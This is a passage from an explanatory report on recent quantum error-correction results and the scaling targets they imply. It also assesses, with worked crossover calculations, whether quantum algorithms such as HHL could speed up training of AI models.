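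In each run, the team prepared a logical qubit in a known state, put it through 20 cycles of checks and read it out to see whether it had changed. At distance 3 the qubit failed in 178 of 15,840 runs, at distance 5 in 17 of 21,600, and at distance 7 in 3 of 29,000. These rates are about 550, 38 and 5 errors per million cycles.

The team puts the average improvement at twelvefold per step in distance. Errors fell about fourteenfold from distance 3 to 5 but only seven- to eightfold from 5 to 7. The last figure is very uncertain because it rests on only three failures at distance 7, and the true error rate at that distance could easily be three per million or nine.

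Part of the improvement came from correcting leakage. A barium ion can slip out of the two energy levels that represent 0 and 1 into one of six nearby levels, where it spreads errors to other ions. The team used laser pulses to return most leaked ions to the original two levels while the machine was already cooling its ions, so the fix took no extra time. Adding the pulses to an older method cut errors fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

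Lavasani and colleagues also ran random sequences of up to 209 Clifford operations on pairs of logical qubits. At distance 5, they found about 70 errors per million operations, compared with about 950 for unprotected qubits. The protected rate is still 14 times the storage rate at distance 7, but much of that difference is due to the smaller code, since a stored qubit at distance 5 had 38 errors per million. A pair of distance-7 qubits would have needed 146 ions, more than Helios has.

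The team didn't attempt T gates, and *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) explains why they are difficult. In the colour code, the type of code used on Helios, a machine can perform every Clifford operation by acting on the physical qubits one by one, but this doesn't work for the T gate. The usual solution is to prepare a "magic state" separately and use it up to perform one T gate. The decoder also has to keep pace with the machine, because the machine's next step depends on a measurement it has just made. The Helios team decoded its data afterwards, mostly with software too slow for live use. It also tested faster decoders, including neural networks, on recorded data, and these seemed quick enough for live use.

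Two outside researchers praised Quantinuum's result. In a Quantinuum press release (2026), Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories said the company had shown "a logical qubit nearly 100x better than its component physical qubits". He thinks a scaled-up version could do useful work with fewer than a million physical qubits. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech called the result "definitely an impressive technical advance" but said it is not yet clear whether errors will stay as rare in more complex operations, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), which cites New Scientist.

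The best result on any other type of hardware had come from Google's 105-qubit Willow chip, which uses superconducting circuits. It made 772 errors per million cycles in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, or about 150 times as many as Helios. When Google introduced Willow in 2024, each increase in code distance roughly halved its errors. A Harvard team's 448-atom machine achieved a similar 2.14-fold reduction, as Grassellino notes. Willow has a large advantage in speed, completing a cycle thousands of times faster than Helios.

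### What the trend would mean if it continued

Five errors per million cycles is an excellent laboratory result, but it is far too many for a long calculation. If each logical qubit had this error rate, a machine with 100 of them would have an error about once every 2,000 cycles. Running 1,000 logical qubits for a billion cycles creates a trillion chances for an error, so engineers often aim for an error rate of one in a trillion.

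The Helios results allow a rough estimate of how many physical qubits that would take. The code used 7, 19 and 37 data qubits at distances 3, 5 and 7, following the formula (3d² + 1)/4. Getting from five errors per million to one per trillion requires a five-millionfold improvement. Six more twelvefold steps would give a factor of about 3 million, and seven would give about 36 million, so the code would need a distance of 19 or 21.

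| Distance | Data qubits per logical qubit | Including check qubits | Errors per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 550 per million (measured) |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 38 per million (measured) |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 5 per million (measured) |
| 13 | 127 | 253 | 3 per billion (extrapolated) |
| 19 | 271 | 541 | 1.7 per trillion (extrapolated) |
| 21 | 331 | 661 | 0.14 per trillion (extrapolated) |

A hundred logical qubits would then need between 27,000 and 33,000 data qubits, which matches Quantinuum's projection of about 30,000. On Helios, though, the checks used nearly as many ions as the data, and at that ratio the total would be roughly 54,000 to 66,000 qubits. A future machine could share a smaller set of check qubits between groups, but each cycle would take longer.

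Live Science reports that Quantinuum compares its 30,000 physical qubits with about 900,000 for a superconducting machine. The higher number is easy to reproduce. At distance d, the surface code uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits per logical qubit, including check qubits. If errors start at 772 per million at distance 7 and halve each time the distance grows by 2, reaching one in a trillion takes a distance of 67. That is about 9,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, or 900,000 for 100 logical qubits. If Quantinuum calculated it this way, it counted check qubits for the superconducting machine but not for its own. With them included, its machine would still need only about a fifteenth as many physical qubits.

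The extrapolation assumes that errors keep falling at the same rate far beyond distance 7. The size of the code needed is not very sensitive to the exact rate. If each further step cut errors only 7.6-fold, as the last measured step did, the code would need a distance of 23 and 397 data qubits.

A floor on the error rate would be much more serious. It might arise if some rare event disturbed many ions at once, since a larger code wouldn't help much against that. The distance-7 experiment covered 580,000 cycles, so it would probably have missed an event that happens once in ten million cycles. Lavasani and colleagues looked for lasting patterns in the errors and found that failed checks were related only to others in the same or adjacent cycles. That is encouraging, but it can't rule out events too rare to have occurred during the experiment.

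The extrapolation also assumes that a machine with 30,000 ions, about 300 times as many as Helios, would be just as accurate. In the team's simulation of Helios, 36% of the error budget came from errors in idle qubits, mostly connected with moving the ions. A larger machine might have to move them further. The estimate covers only storage, and a working computer would need more qubits to prepare magic states.

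Other codes strike a different balance between the number of physical qubits and the error rate. In September, Quantinuum stored logical qubits on Helios with a code called Helix, which used only 10 physical qubits for each logical one. The error rate was 46 per million, according to Quantum Computing Report, about ten times the rate of the colour code at distance 7.

### IBM's 70 logical qubits

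In July 2026 IBM (2026) announced a calculation with 70 logical qubits, carried out with the University of Chicago. The circuit contained 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, and the machine finished in about 15 minutes. Jay Gambetta, who directs IBM Research, took the result as proof that the "quantum advantage era" had arrived. IBM (2026) later reported progress of up to 70 logical qubits and 438 hard operations, without explaining why the number of operations was lower than before.

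These logical qubits have much weaker protection than those on Helios. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version of the experiment with 64 logical qubits and 314 T gates. It used 76 physical qubits, 12 of them to check for errors. Twelve check qubits can detect most errors but can't locate them well enough to repair them, so the machine discarded every run that failed a check and kept about one in 2,600.

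Even for the surviving runs, Martiel and colleagues could guarantee only a fidelity of at least 0.349, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how close a quantum state is to the intended one. They acknowledge that the method can't scale up indefinitely. If the circuit were twice as long and errors just as frequent, roughly one run in 7 million would survive. Quantinuum has used the term just as loosely. Its *Skinny Logic* describes getting 94 "error-detected" logical qubits out of Helios, which has 98 physical ones.

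The claim to have beaten classical computers didn't last long either. The July circuit arranged its qubits in a line, which let researchers simulate it in about 159 GPU-hours. The experimenters then joined the ends of the line to make a ring, which ruled out that shortcut. In November, Qiu and colleagues simulated the ring version on eight GPUs. The simulation took 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer, and reached a fidelity of at least 0.908. Qiu and colleagues also reproduced an earlier 70-qubit experiment that had no T gates inside the circuit.

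The design that made IBM's results trustworthy also made them easier to simulate. T gates can be placed only where they don't set off the checks. Most such places are near the end of the circuit, where T gates add little to the work of simulating the circuit classically. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of 73 layers. Qiu and colleagues don't think that every verifiable experiment has this weakness. They also estimate that their method for circuits without internal T gates becomes impractical on GPU clusters somewhere between 80 and 90 qubits, so IBM could regain the lead with a slightly larger machine. IBM's experiment mainly contributed a way to measure how well a quantum computer performed a task without simulating the task.

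### Targets for 2028 and beyond

The US Energy Department wants a quantum computer that can perform 100,000 hard operations on 100 logical qubits by late 2028. IBM describes this as a roughly 230-fold increase in hard operations over its own experiments. The gap is wider than that, because IBM can't reach the target by discarding failed runs and will need a machine that corrects errors as it runs.

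The department has already lowered the minimum number of logical qubits it requires. An earlier specification, reported by Quantum Computing Report, was for 150 to 250, with an error rate of one in 100 million. The competition it launched in September has a minimum of 100, with bonuses for 150 and 200, according to FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race*. Darío Gil, the undersecretary who expects AI and quantum computing to converge, told reporters that about 100 logical qubits are possible as early as 2028. Planned prizes and other funding total $215 million, but MeriTalk's *DOE Opens $215M Quantum Genesis Competition for Fault-Tolerant Systems* reports that only $2.5 million is for fiscal 2026 and the rest depends on Congress.

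If the Helios trend held, an error rate of one in 100 million would require distance 13, or 127 data qubits per logical qubit. A hundred logical qubits would take 12,700 data qubits, about 130 times as many qubits as Helios has, and Quantinuum would have two years to build the machine. A more compact code could greatly reduce that number. IBM has chosen one that protects 12 logical qubits with 288 physical qubits, compared with nearly 3,000 for the surface code, according to *How IBM’s quantum architecture could design materials physics can’t yet explain* (Buntz, 2025).

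IBM plans to use this approach in Starling, a machine due in 2029 that would run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits. Its successor, Blue Jay, is due in 2033 and would run a billion operations on 2,000 logical qubits, according to Computer Weekly's *IBM updates path to fault-tolerant quantum computing*.

Quantinuum expects its first universal fault-tolerant computer, Apollo, by 2029. TechSpot reports plans for thousands of physical qubits and hundreds of logical ones. That is at most tens of physical qubits per logical qubit, while the colour code needs 61 data qubits at distance 9 and 271 at distance 19. Apollo will therefore have to use a more compact code, such as Helix, or accept an error rate much closer to today's than to one in a trillion.

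### What useful calculations need

The best-known uses for a quantum computer are in chemistry and code-breaking. Chemists would like to simulate FeMoCo, a cluster of metal and sulphur atoms that helps bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Industry makes ammonia for fertiliser at high temperature and pressure, and an accurate simulation might suggest a process that works under milder conditions. A large quantum computer could also break RSA, a widely used form of encryption that relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. *Quantum Advantage in Resource Estimation* (Simon and Love, 2025) reports that, by the best estimates, both tasks need thousands of logical qubits and billions of operations.

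| Machine or task | Logical qubits | Operations | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's experiments | Up to 70, with error detection only | 438 hard operations | 2026 |
| US Energy Department target | 100 | 100,000 hard operations | Late 2028 |
| IBM Starling | 200 | 100 million | 2029 |
| Quantinuum Apollo | Hundreds | No figure | 2029 |
| IBM Blue Jay | 2,000 | 1 billion | 2033 |
| FeMoCo or RSA | Thousands | Billions | |

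The figures for Starling and Blue Jay may include easy operations as well as hard ones, so they aren't directly comparable with the government's target. Even if all the operations counted are hard ones, only Blue Jay comes near the requirements for FeMoCo or RSA. If IBM keeps to its schedule, the best-established uses of quantum computing will become feasible around 2033 at the earliest.

It is less clear what the machines of 2028 and 2029 could do. According to The Vanguard USA, Thomas Wong of Creighton University told New Scientist that known useful applications need on the order of 100 logical qubits. That is a sensible minimum, because a general calculation on 100 perfect qubits is far too large for a classical computer to simulate directly. But the machine must also be able to run all the operations in a useful calculation before it fails. Simon and Love think it is unclear whether machines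 limited to millions of operations will beat classical computers at anything practical.

Funders of these machines are still looking for such tasks. The Energy Department has named eight scientific problems for judging the first fault-tolerant computers. In 2026 Google Research invited proposals for algorithms that could use relatively few logical qubits to solve problems that are impractical for classical computers. The department's advisers found broad agreement that developers should measure progress by the scientific problems a machine solves, not by its hardware alone.

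Better algorithms could make useful calculations possible sooner. A study of the workload at NERSC, an American scientific supercomputing centre, found that estimates of the qubits and operations needed for scientific problems had fallen sharply over five years, according to The Quantum Insider's *NERSC Study Sees Quantum Computing Nearing Practical Use For U.S. Science*.

Simon and Love suggest that early machines could speed this up. Many chemistry algorithms divide a molecule's evolution into short steps, each of which introduces a small error. Classical computers can't calculate the total error for a large molecule, so programmers assume a pessimistic limit and use far more steps than they need. A small quantum computer could measure the error instead. In tests on systems of up to 14 qubits, this reduced the number of operations about a hundredfold, and Simon and Love predict a thousandfold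 reduction at 100 qubits. If they are right, one of the first practical uses of a quantum computer will be to work out how large the next one needs to be. But the prediction extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested, and their estimate of the work needed to measure the error leaves out preparing the molecule's initial state, which could be considerable.

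## Whether a quantum computer could train an AI model faster

In theory, a quantum algorithm offers a speed-up if the number of steps it needs grows more slowly with problem size than the number a classical algorithm needs. A quantum computer running it can still finish later, because each step may take longer. Current quantum technology is unlikely to overtake classical chips in the speed of elementary operations, according to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report on a US government workshop, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer operations.

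A quadratic speed-up cuts N steps to about the square root of N, so a trillion steps become a million. An exponential speed-up cuts N steps to a number that grows with the logarithm of N, so a trillion steps might become 40. The crossover point is the problem size and running time beyond which the quantum computer finishes first. Almost any speed-up has a crossover point, but it may be at a problem size that nobody will ever need.

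### What training consists of

Developers train a language model on text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each step, the chips run a batch of tokens through the model and compare its predictions with the real text. They then calculate the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly, and adjust every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats with a new batch, and each step starts from the parameters that the last one produced.

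Almost all the work in training a model is multiplication and addition. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating the gradient takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the largest runs of 2025. The training steps have to happen in order, but the operations within a step can run in parallel on thousands of chips. Training Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model took about a million GPU-hours, or 21 days on 2,048 GPUs, according to *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026).

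A quantum computer is best suited to problems with a small input, an enormous calculation and a small answer. Training has a huge input, the text, and a huge output, the parameters, and both are classical data. The calculation is long, but it consists of simple operations that conventional chips already do efficiently in parallel. Developers also like to check a model's progress and save copies during training, but measuring a quantum computer partway through a calculation destroys most of the information it holds.

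### A quadratic speed-up on the clock

The best-known quadratic speed-up comes from Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method. If one of N possibilities is right and there is no clue to which, an ordinary computer may have to check all N, while Grover's algorithm needs about √N checks. Many proposals for speeding up machine learning use it or a closely related algorithm.

Suppose a quantum computer takes 10 microseconds per logical step and competes with an AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the classical side performs R operations a second and each quantum step takes t seconds, then:

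classical time = N / R

quantum time = t × √N

The two times are equal when √N = R × t. Here R × t is 10¹⁰, so the quantum computer overtakes the chip at 10²⁰ steps, after about 28 hours.

But nobody trains a large model on one chip. Against 100,000 such chips, the crossover moves to 10³⁰ steps, which a quantum computer would take about 320 years to reach. The crossover time is R × t², so it grows in proportion to the number of chips and to the square of the time per quantum step. Cutting each step to one microsecond would reduce the 320 years to 3.2.

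Adding more quantum computers helps less than adding more chips. If P machines share a search, each covers N/P possibilities in √(N/P) steps, so 100,000 machines finish only about 316 times sooner than one. Getting back to 28 hours would take one quantum computer for every chip.

Most of the simplifications here favour the quantum computer. The calculation treats one quantum step as equal to one classical operation, although a multiplication takes many quantum steps, and it assumes loading the data takes no time. It favours the classical computer by assuming that the work divides perfectly among 100,000 chips, which is roughly true of a search but not of every problem.

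Even on these terms, a quantum computer would be slower for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The 100,000 chips would need about 12 days, while the quantum computer would take 10¹³ steps, or about three years. The comparison also assumes, in the quantum computer's favor, that a suitable algorithm exists. Training isn't a search through N separate possibilities, and nobody knows how to cut the number of operations in a whole run to its square root.

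Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. They work at Google, and one of them, Hartmut Neven, now predicts with Maria Spiropulu that AI will become quantum AI. They estimated that one hard operation would take an error-corrected superconducting machine about 170 microseconds. They then looked at simulated annealing, an optimisation method that tries small random changes and keeps most of the good ones. Each try would take the quantum computer 440 milliseconds and a single classical processor core 7 nanoseconds. The table shows how long both would have to run before the quantum computer caught up, depending on the size of the speed-up. With a cubic speed-up, the classical computer needs the cube of the number of tries the quantum computer needs, and with a quartic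 one, the fourth power.

| Speed-up | Against one core | Against a classical system 1,000 times faster | Against one a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Simulated annealing is thought to allow only a quadratic speed-up, so the lower rows just show how much the exponent matters. Error correction that ran a thousand times faster would cut the 880 years to under eight hours, but Babbush and colleagues think that would take a significant breakthrough.

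*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) compares a hypothetical quantum computer with a single classical chip the size of Nvidia's A100, under assumptions that almost all favor the quantum computer. The quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits and takes 10 microseconds per operation. It would perform about 10,500 multiplications of 16-bit numbers a second. The A100 performs 195 trillion, and a chip designed for the purpose could perform 550 trillion.

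They then calculated how many multiplications each try could contain if the quantum computer had to overtake a conventional one within a million seconds, or about 12 days. With a quadratic speed-up, the limit is 0.2 of a multiplication, which is too little for any useful calculation. It rises to 45,800 with a cubic speed-up and 2.8 million with a quartic one. Hoefler and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft when they did this research, listed many current approaches to machine learning training as likely dead ends.

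Comparing costs leads to much the same conclusion. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) estimated from cloud prices in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* that a dollar buys about 10¹³ times as many classical operations as error-corrected quantum ones. At that ratio, Grover's algorithm breaks even with classical search when there are 10²⁶ possibilities. A natural use would be finding the best settings for a training run, but the largest such search they know of tried several hundred possibilities.

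A quantum algorithm for matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, reduces the number of steps by a factor of about N for N-by-N matrices, if an approximate answer is enough. The matrices would need about 10¹³ rows to make up for a 10¹³-fold handicap, but the matrices in Meta's largest Llama 3 model have around 16,000. The handicap will shrink as quantum computers improve, but Gundlach and colleagues accounted for trends in superconducting hardware and still found no practical gain for this kind of multiplication in the near future.

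### The quantum linear-system algorithm and its conditions

An exponential speed-up could overcome even a 10¹³-fold handicap. Most hopes of finding one for machine learning go back to *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008). Their algorithm, called HHL after their initials, works on the equation Ax = b, where A is a table of coefficients (a matrix), b is a list of known values and x is the list of unknowns. Fitting a line to data, for example, requires solving such a system.

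A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and solving the equations means undoing each stretch. HHL stores b in the amplitudes of a quantum state, separates the state into those directions and divides each part by its stretch factor. The resulting amplitudes encode x. Forty qubits have about a trillion amplitudes, enough to encode as many unknowns, and the running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns.

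Scott Aaronson's 2015 commentary *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* lists four conditions for this speed-up. If any one of them is not met, the speed-up can disappear.

1. Cheap loading. The computer must be able to turn the list b into a quantum state quickly.
2. Sparse data. Each equation should involve only a few of the unknowns, and the computer must be able to look up quickly which ones.
3. Good conditioning. The largest stretch factor must not be too many times bigger than the smallest, because the running time grows with that ratio, the condition number.
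4. Small output. The user must be satisfied with a summary of x, such as a weighted average of its entries or the position of an unusually large one.

Harrow and colleagues had acknowledged that the output must be small, and they addressed only cases in which the user doesn't need x itself.

Loading a language model's training data into a quantum computer would be a serious problem. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their hypothetical quantum computer could take in one gigabit a second, a ten-thousandth of what one chip can. At that rate, ten trillion tokens of 16 bits each would take 44 hours to load. That would be acceptable if it happened once, but many quantum algorithms read the data repeatedly, and without a special memory all of it would have to be loaded again for each read. A million reads would take about 5,000 years.

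The special memory is quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would return many stored values at once in superposition. The leading design activates only a few components for each request. But it still needs at least one component per stored value, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that correcting errors in all of them would cancel the time saved, though some algorithms tolerate enough errors to work without correction. Aaronson adds that the memory mustn't need an active processor for every number it stores, because the same number of ordinary processors working in parallel could solve the equations in about (log n)² steps without a quantum computer.

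Researchers have started to calculate the speed-up without QRAM. *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026), a review, cites work by Rattew and colleagues on networks with several layers, where the speed-up can fall from exponential to polynomial. Crossover times would then be long, as they are for quadratic speed-ups, unless the polynomial speed-up is much larger than quadratic.

Reading out the solution is just as hard. Each run of HHL ends in a measurement that gives a small random sample of the solution. Recovering all n entries with an overall error of ε takes at least about n/ε² runs. For a trillion parameters and an error of 1%, that is 10¹⁶ runs, which would take about 300 million years at one second each.

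### Speed-ups that classical algorithms matched

Conditions that make a problem easy for a quantum computer can make it easy for an ordinary one too. Aaronson showed this for a 2013 quantum algorithm by Lloyd, Mohseni and Rebentrost, which sorts an item into one of two groups by comparing its list of n features with each group's average. The algorithm needs only about log n steps, provided the computer can load the lists quickly. The straightforward way of loading them fails if a few entries are much larger than the rest. If none are, an ordinary computer can estimate the comparison by sampling entries at random, in at most about the square of the number of steps the quantum algorithm needs.

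A more famous case involved recommendation systems, which predict what a customer will like from a huge table of people and products. A quantum algorithm appeared to do this exponentially faster than any classical one. It relied on a data structure that let it load rows of the table quickly. In 2018 Ewin Tang, a computer scientist, found that a similar structure lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with larger entries more likely to be picked. If people's tastes follow fairly few patterns, those samples are enough to make good recommendations. *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains that Tang's result reduced the quantum advantage from exponential to at most polynomial and cast doubt on many similar claims.

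Tang (2019), in *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling*, describes the underlying problem as an unfair comparison. The quantum algorithms start and finish with quantum states, so researchers were comparing them with classical algorithms that had a harder task. If preparing the starting state takes too long, the quantum algorithm may be no faster than the classical one.

Researchers have since matched several other quantum routines in the same way. *A Quantum-Inspired Dequantization Method for Diagonally Weighted Matrix Functions* (September 2026) does this for a routine used in a learning method based on random features. It also cautions that a quantum routine may have a fast classical equivalent even when the sampling trick doesn't apply directly, because an ordinary computer may be able to work with the separate parts of the problem.

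These classical methods can't replace HHL in every case. Harrow and colleagues proved that any quantum calculation can be rewritten as a system of linear equations for HHL to solve, so a fast classical substitute that always worked would mean quantum computers had no exponential advantage at anything. Aaronson notes that the equations in this proof are extremely artificial. *Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), another review, concludes that a real advantage is likely only for data with the right structure. Nobody has shown that the data used to train language models has that structure.

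### An exponential speed-up for training

*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct attempt to apply HHL to training. It proposes using quantum computers for part of the training of ordinary neural networks and suggests that this could become one of the main uses of quantum computers.

HHL solves only linear equations, and gradient descent isn't linear. Liu and colleagues get round this with a technique called Carleman linearisation. Take a model with one parameter u, which each training step changes according to this rule:

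new u = (1 + a) × u + b × u²

The rule becomes linear if u² counts as a separate unknown. But u² then needs its own rule, which involves u³ and u⁴, and so on without end. The list has to stop somewhere, perhaps at u³, and leaving out the rest introduces an error. The total error stays small if each training step shrinks past errors. Liu and colleagues call such training dissipative.

The full procedure has five steps:

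1. Train a network on ordinary chips, then prune it, setting most of its weights (the main parameters) to zero.
2. Write the effect of one training step as a polynomial and make it linear by adding products of parameters as new unknowns.
3. Combine a whole series of training steps, say 100, into one enormous linear system.
4. Load the few remaining weights and solve the system with a version of HHL.
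5. Measure the result many times to recover the new weights.

For a model with a million parameters, stopping the list at products of three gives about 10¹⁸ unknowns per training step, or 10²⁰ for 100 steps. No ordinary computer could store them all, but 67 qubits have enough amplitudes. In theory, the quantum computer's running time grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of parameters. It also grows with the number of training steps, or with the square of that number if the training isn't fully dissipative.

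The pruning is meant to solve the loading and readout problems without QRAM, because a quantum computer can load or read a short list of non-zero weights fairly efficiently. The approach also needs small training steps and sparse equations. Liu and colleagues think a classical algorithm is unlikely to match it, as one did the quantum recommendation algorithm, because an efficient classical method for every system of this kind would also efficiently solve every problem that a quantum computer can. As with HHL, though, this argument covers the hardest cases and may not apply to neural networks.

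The researchers tested on ordinary computers whether real networks meet the conditions. In one test, they pruned an image classifier with 7 million parameters, keeping the largest 10% of them. Training was dissipative at first, but then the estimated error began to grow exponentially, so they suggest reading out the weights and reloading them every 100 steps, which resets the error but loses some accuracy. For a network with 103 million parameters, they checked only the moment just after pruning, when the conditions looked favorable. These tests support the claim that training can be dissipative for a short time, but they don't measure how long a quantum computer would take.

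Later proposals have much the same conditions. *Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Robust Training* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to training that makes a model harder to fool with altered inputs. Such training takes a lot of computation on ordinary chips, because the software has to work out a new attack on the model before every update. The researchers tested the approach in simulation on a classifier with 60 parameters that recognises handwritten digits from 0 to 4.

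Neven, Alexander Zlokapa and Seth Lloyd proposed a different method in 2021 for very wide and deep networks, which behave more simply and predictably than ordinary ones. Gundlach and colleagues call it tantalising because its running time could grow only logarithmically with the amount of data. But it needs QRAM, and it gives the answers a trained network would give without producing a trained network that could run on ordinary chips.

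### The Fraunhofer estimate

Wolf and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich worked out how long Liu and colleagues' method would take. For a window of 100 training steps, they made three comparisons, each including more of the work than the last. The table gives the results for an output of 100 non-zero weights, the smallest fixed number they tried.

| Work included | Classical competitor | Crossover model size | Crossover time |
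|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the linear system once | A classical solver for the same system | About 10³ parameters | About 10⁹ seconds (30 years) |
| Loading and readout as well | The same classical solver | About 10⁶ parameters | About 10¹⁹ seconds (300 billion years) |
| The full training procedure | Ordinary gradient descent | About 10²¹ parameters | Over 10²⁰ seconds (trillions of years) |

Taken alone, the quantum solver has a running time that grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters d, while the classical solver's grows with d³. The quantum solver becomes faster at only a thousand parameters, but a single run at that size takes 30 years. At 10 nanoseconds per hard operation, such a run needs about 10¹⁷ operations, 100 million times as many as IBM plans for the machine it expects in 2033.

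The measuring method needs roughly r³/ε² runs to recover r weights with error ε, so reading out 100 weights with an error of 1% multiplies the time by about 10 billion. Each run also gets slower as r grows, so the total time rises in proportion to r⁵. With 10,000 weights, the crossover is at about 10⁸ parameters and 10²⁹ seconds.

The jump from 10⁶ to 10²¹ parameters comes mainly from comparing the quantum computer with ordinary gradient descent instead of a classical solver for the same giant linear system. Nobody would train a network classically by solving that system, which is set up only to suit the quantum computer. By the study's own figures, a slow processor would take about two days to run 100 steps of gradient descent on a model with a million parameters. The quantum computer and the classical solver would each take hundreds of billions of years to do the same 100 steps.

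The full procedure also removes the quantum computer's advantage in scaling. The coefficients of the linear system include the gradient at the start of the window, and calculating it on ordinary chips takes time proportional to d. Gradient descent needs 100 gradients for the same window, so its time is also proportional to d. The two totals are roughly:

quantum procedure = one gradient + a solver and readout cost that barely depends on d

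gradient descent = 100 gradients

For a large enough model, the quantum procedure is faster, but by at most a factor of 100, even if the quantum computer takes no time. A hundredfold speedup would still equal about three years of growth in training compute at 4.5-fold a year. A longer window would raise the limit, but it would slow the quantum solver and give errors more time to build up.

The largest practical problem is sparsity. The quantum computer would update only 100 of the parameters in a model with 10²¹, which is more than a billion times the size of DeepSeek-V3, with its 685 billion. If 10% of the weights are non-zero, as in Liu and colleagues' pruning test, the quantum computer never catches up once readout is included. The quantum computer would keep its advantage in the readout comparison only if the number of non-zero weights grew more slowly than the fifth root of the model's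 size, which is about 250 for a trillion parameters.

### How far the assumptions could move the result

Wolf and colleagues chose several assumptions that favour the quantum computer. Their classical processor performs a billion operations a second, about a millionth of a modern AI chip's speed. Their quantum computer performs a hard operation in 10 nanoseconds, a thousand times faster than Hoefler and colleagues' optimistic machine. They don't count failed runs or the resources needed to produce magic states. They also assume that training is fully dissipative, which requires the error to curve upwards in every direction, like the inside of a bowl. In real networks, the error is flat or curves downwards in many directions.

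Wolf and colleagues' choice of quantum solver has the opposite effect, raising the estimated running time. Their solver's running time grows with κ²/ε², where κ is the condition number and ε is the allowed error. Liu and colleagues had in mind a newer solver whose running time grows with κ × log(1/ε). Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015) had already shown, in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence on precision*, how to avoid the steep increase in running time as ε shrinks. Wolf and colleagues used the older type because it was the only one with a published estimate of the resources it would need on error-corrected hardware. With their values of 202 for κ and 0.01 for ε, the newer formula gives a number about 400,000 times smaller, but the real saving would depend on constants that the formulas leave out.

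The rough calculation below applies such corrections one after another to the full procedure. The readout row assumes that a better method could reduce the number of runs to about r/ε², or from 10 billion to a million.

| Assumption changed | Crossover model size | Crossover time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²¹ parameters | 3 trillion years |
| Newer quantum solver | 10¹⁵ | 8 million years |
| Near-ideal readout as well | 10¹¹ | 800 years |
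| One modern AI chip as the competitor | 10¹⁷ | 800 years |
| 10 microseconds per hard operation | 10²⁰ | 800,000 years |

The exact crossover is very uncertain, and better quantum methods could bring the model size into a realistic range. The training time would be much harder to reduce. Even in the best row, 100 training steps take 800 years, and the quantum computer is being compared with a processor far slower than any that developers use.

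Wolf and colleagues suggest that parallel computing could shorten their crossover times drastically. Parallel chips alone wouldn't, because they would speed up gradient descent. The quantum computer would then need an even larger model to catch up, and its running time would stay about the same. Parallel quantum computers would help, because they could split up the repeated runs needed for the readout, but a fair comparison would give gradient descent as many chips as there are quantum computers.

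### What an algorithm would need

To get around these results, a quantum training algorithm would need at least a cubic or quartic speed-up, and preferably an exponential one. It would also have to start from a small amount of data and produce an answer that is useful without a full readout. It couldn't rely on ordinary chips to calculate a gradient for every parameter first, and there would have to be no classical algorithm with a similar shortcut.

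Some algorithms outside AI come close. Aaronson describes one for calculating how radio waves scatter off an object with a simple shape. The quantum computer can work out the equations from a formula instead of loading them, and an engineer may want only a few numbers from the solution. Another algorithm looks for holes and gaps in a cloud of n data points. It uses about n²/2 distances to explore up to 2ⁿ combinations of points, but it is fast only when a large share of those combinations count.

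Training a language model is hard to fit into this pattern because no short formula describes human writing. Wolf and colleagues suggest looking for networks whose structure, such as symmetry or shared parameters, would let a quantum computer generate the coefficients as needed. Such structure might give the network a short description, but the coefficients also depend on the training data. Models that learn by practising in a simple game or simulation may be more promising, since a few rules can generate endless data. But the known quantum speed-ups for choosing actions in such settings are only quadratic, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that these speed-ups would be worthwhile only with more than 10²⁰ options.

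The output might be easier to shrink. Wolf and colleagues propose redesigning training so that it can use partial solutions. Wang and colleagues want to measure a few quantities related to a model's security without recovering all its parameters. Either approach could make a quantum computer useful for checking or adjusting a model, but this would save much less computation than using it to train the model.

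Gundlach and colleagues also give reasons their pessimism could prove wrong. Researchers can't yet test quantum algorithms at scale, and working machines might help them find much better ones. Progress in GPUs may stall in the 2030s, and quantum computers that use light could run faster than superconducting ones. All of these are possible, but a better algorithm would probably matter most, because a stall in GPUs would only stop the existing gap from growing. New mathematical ideas could also produce better classical algorithms, as Tang's did.

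## Other ways quantum computers might help machine learning

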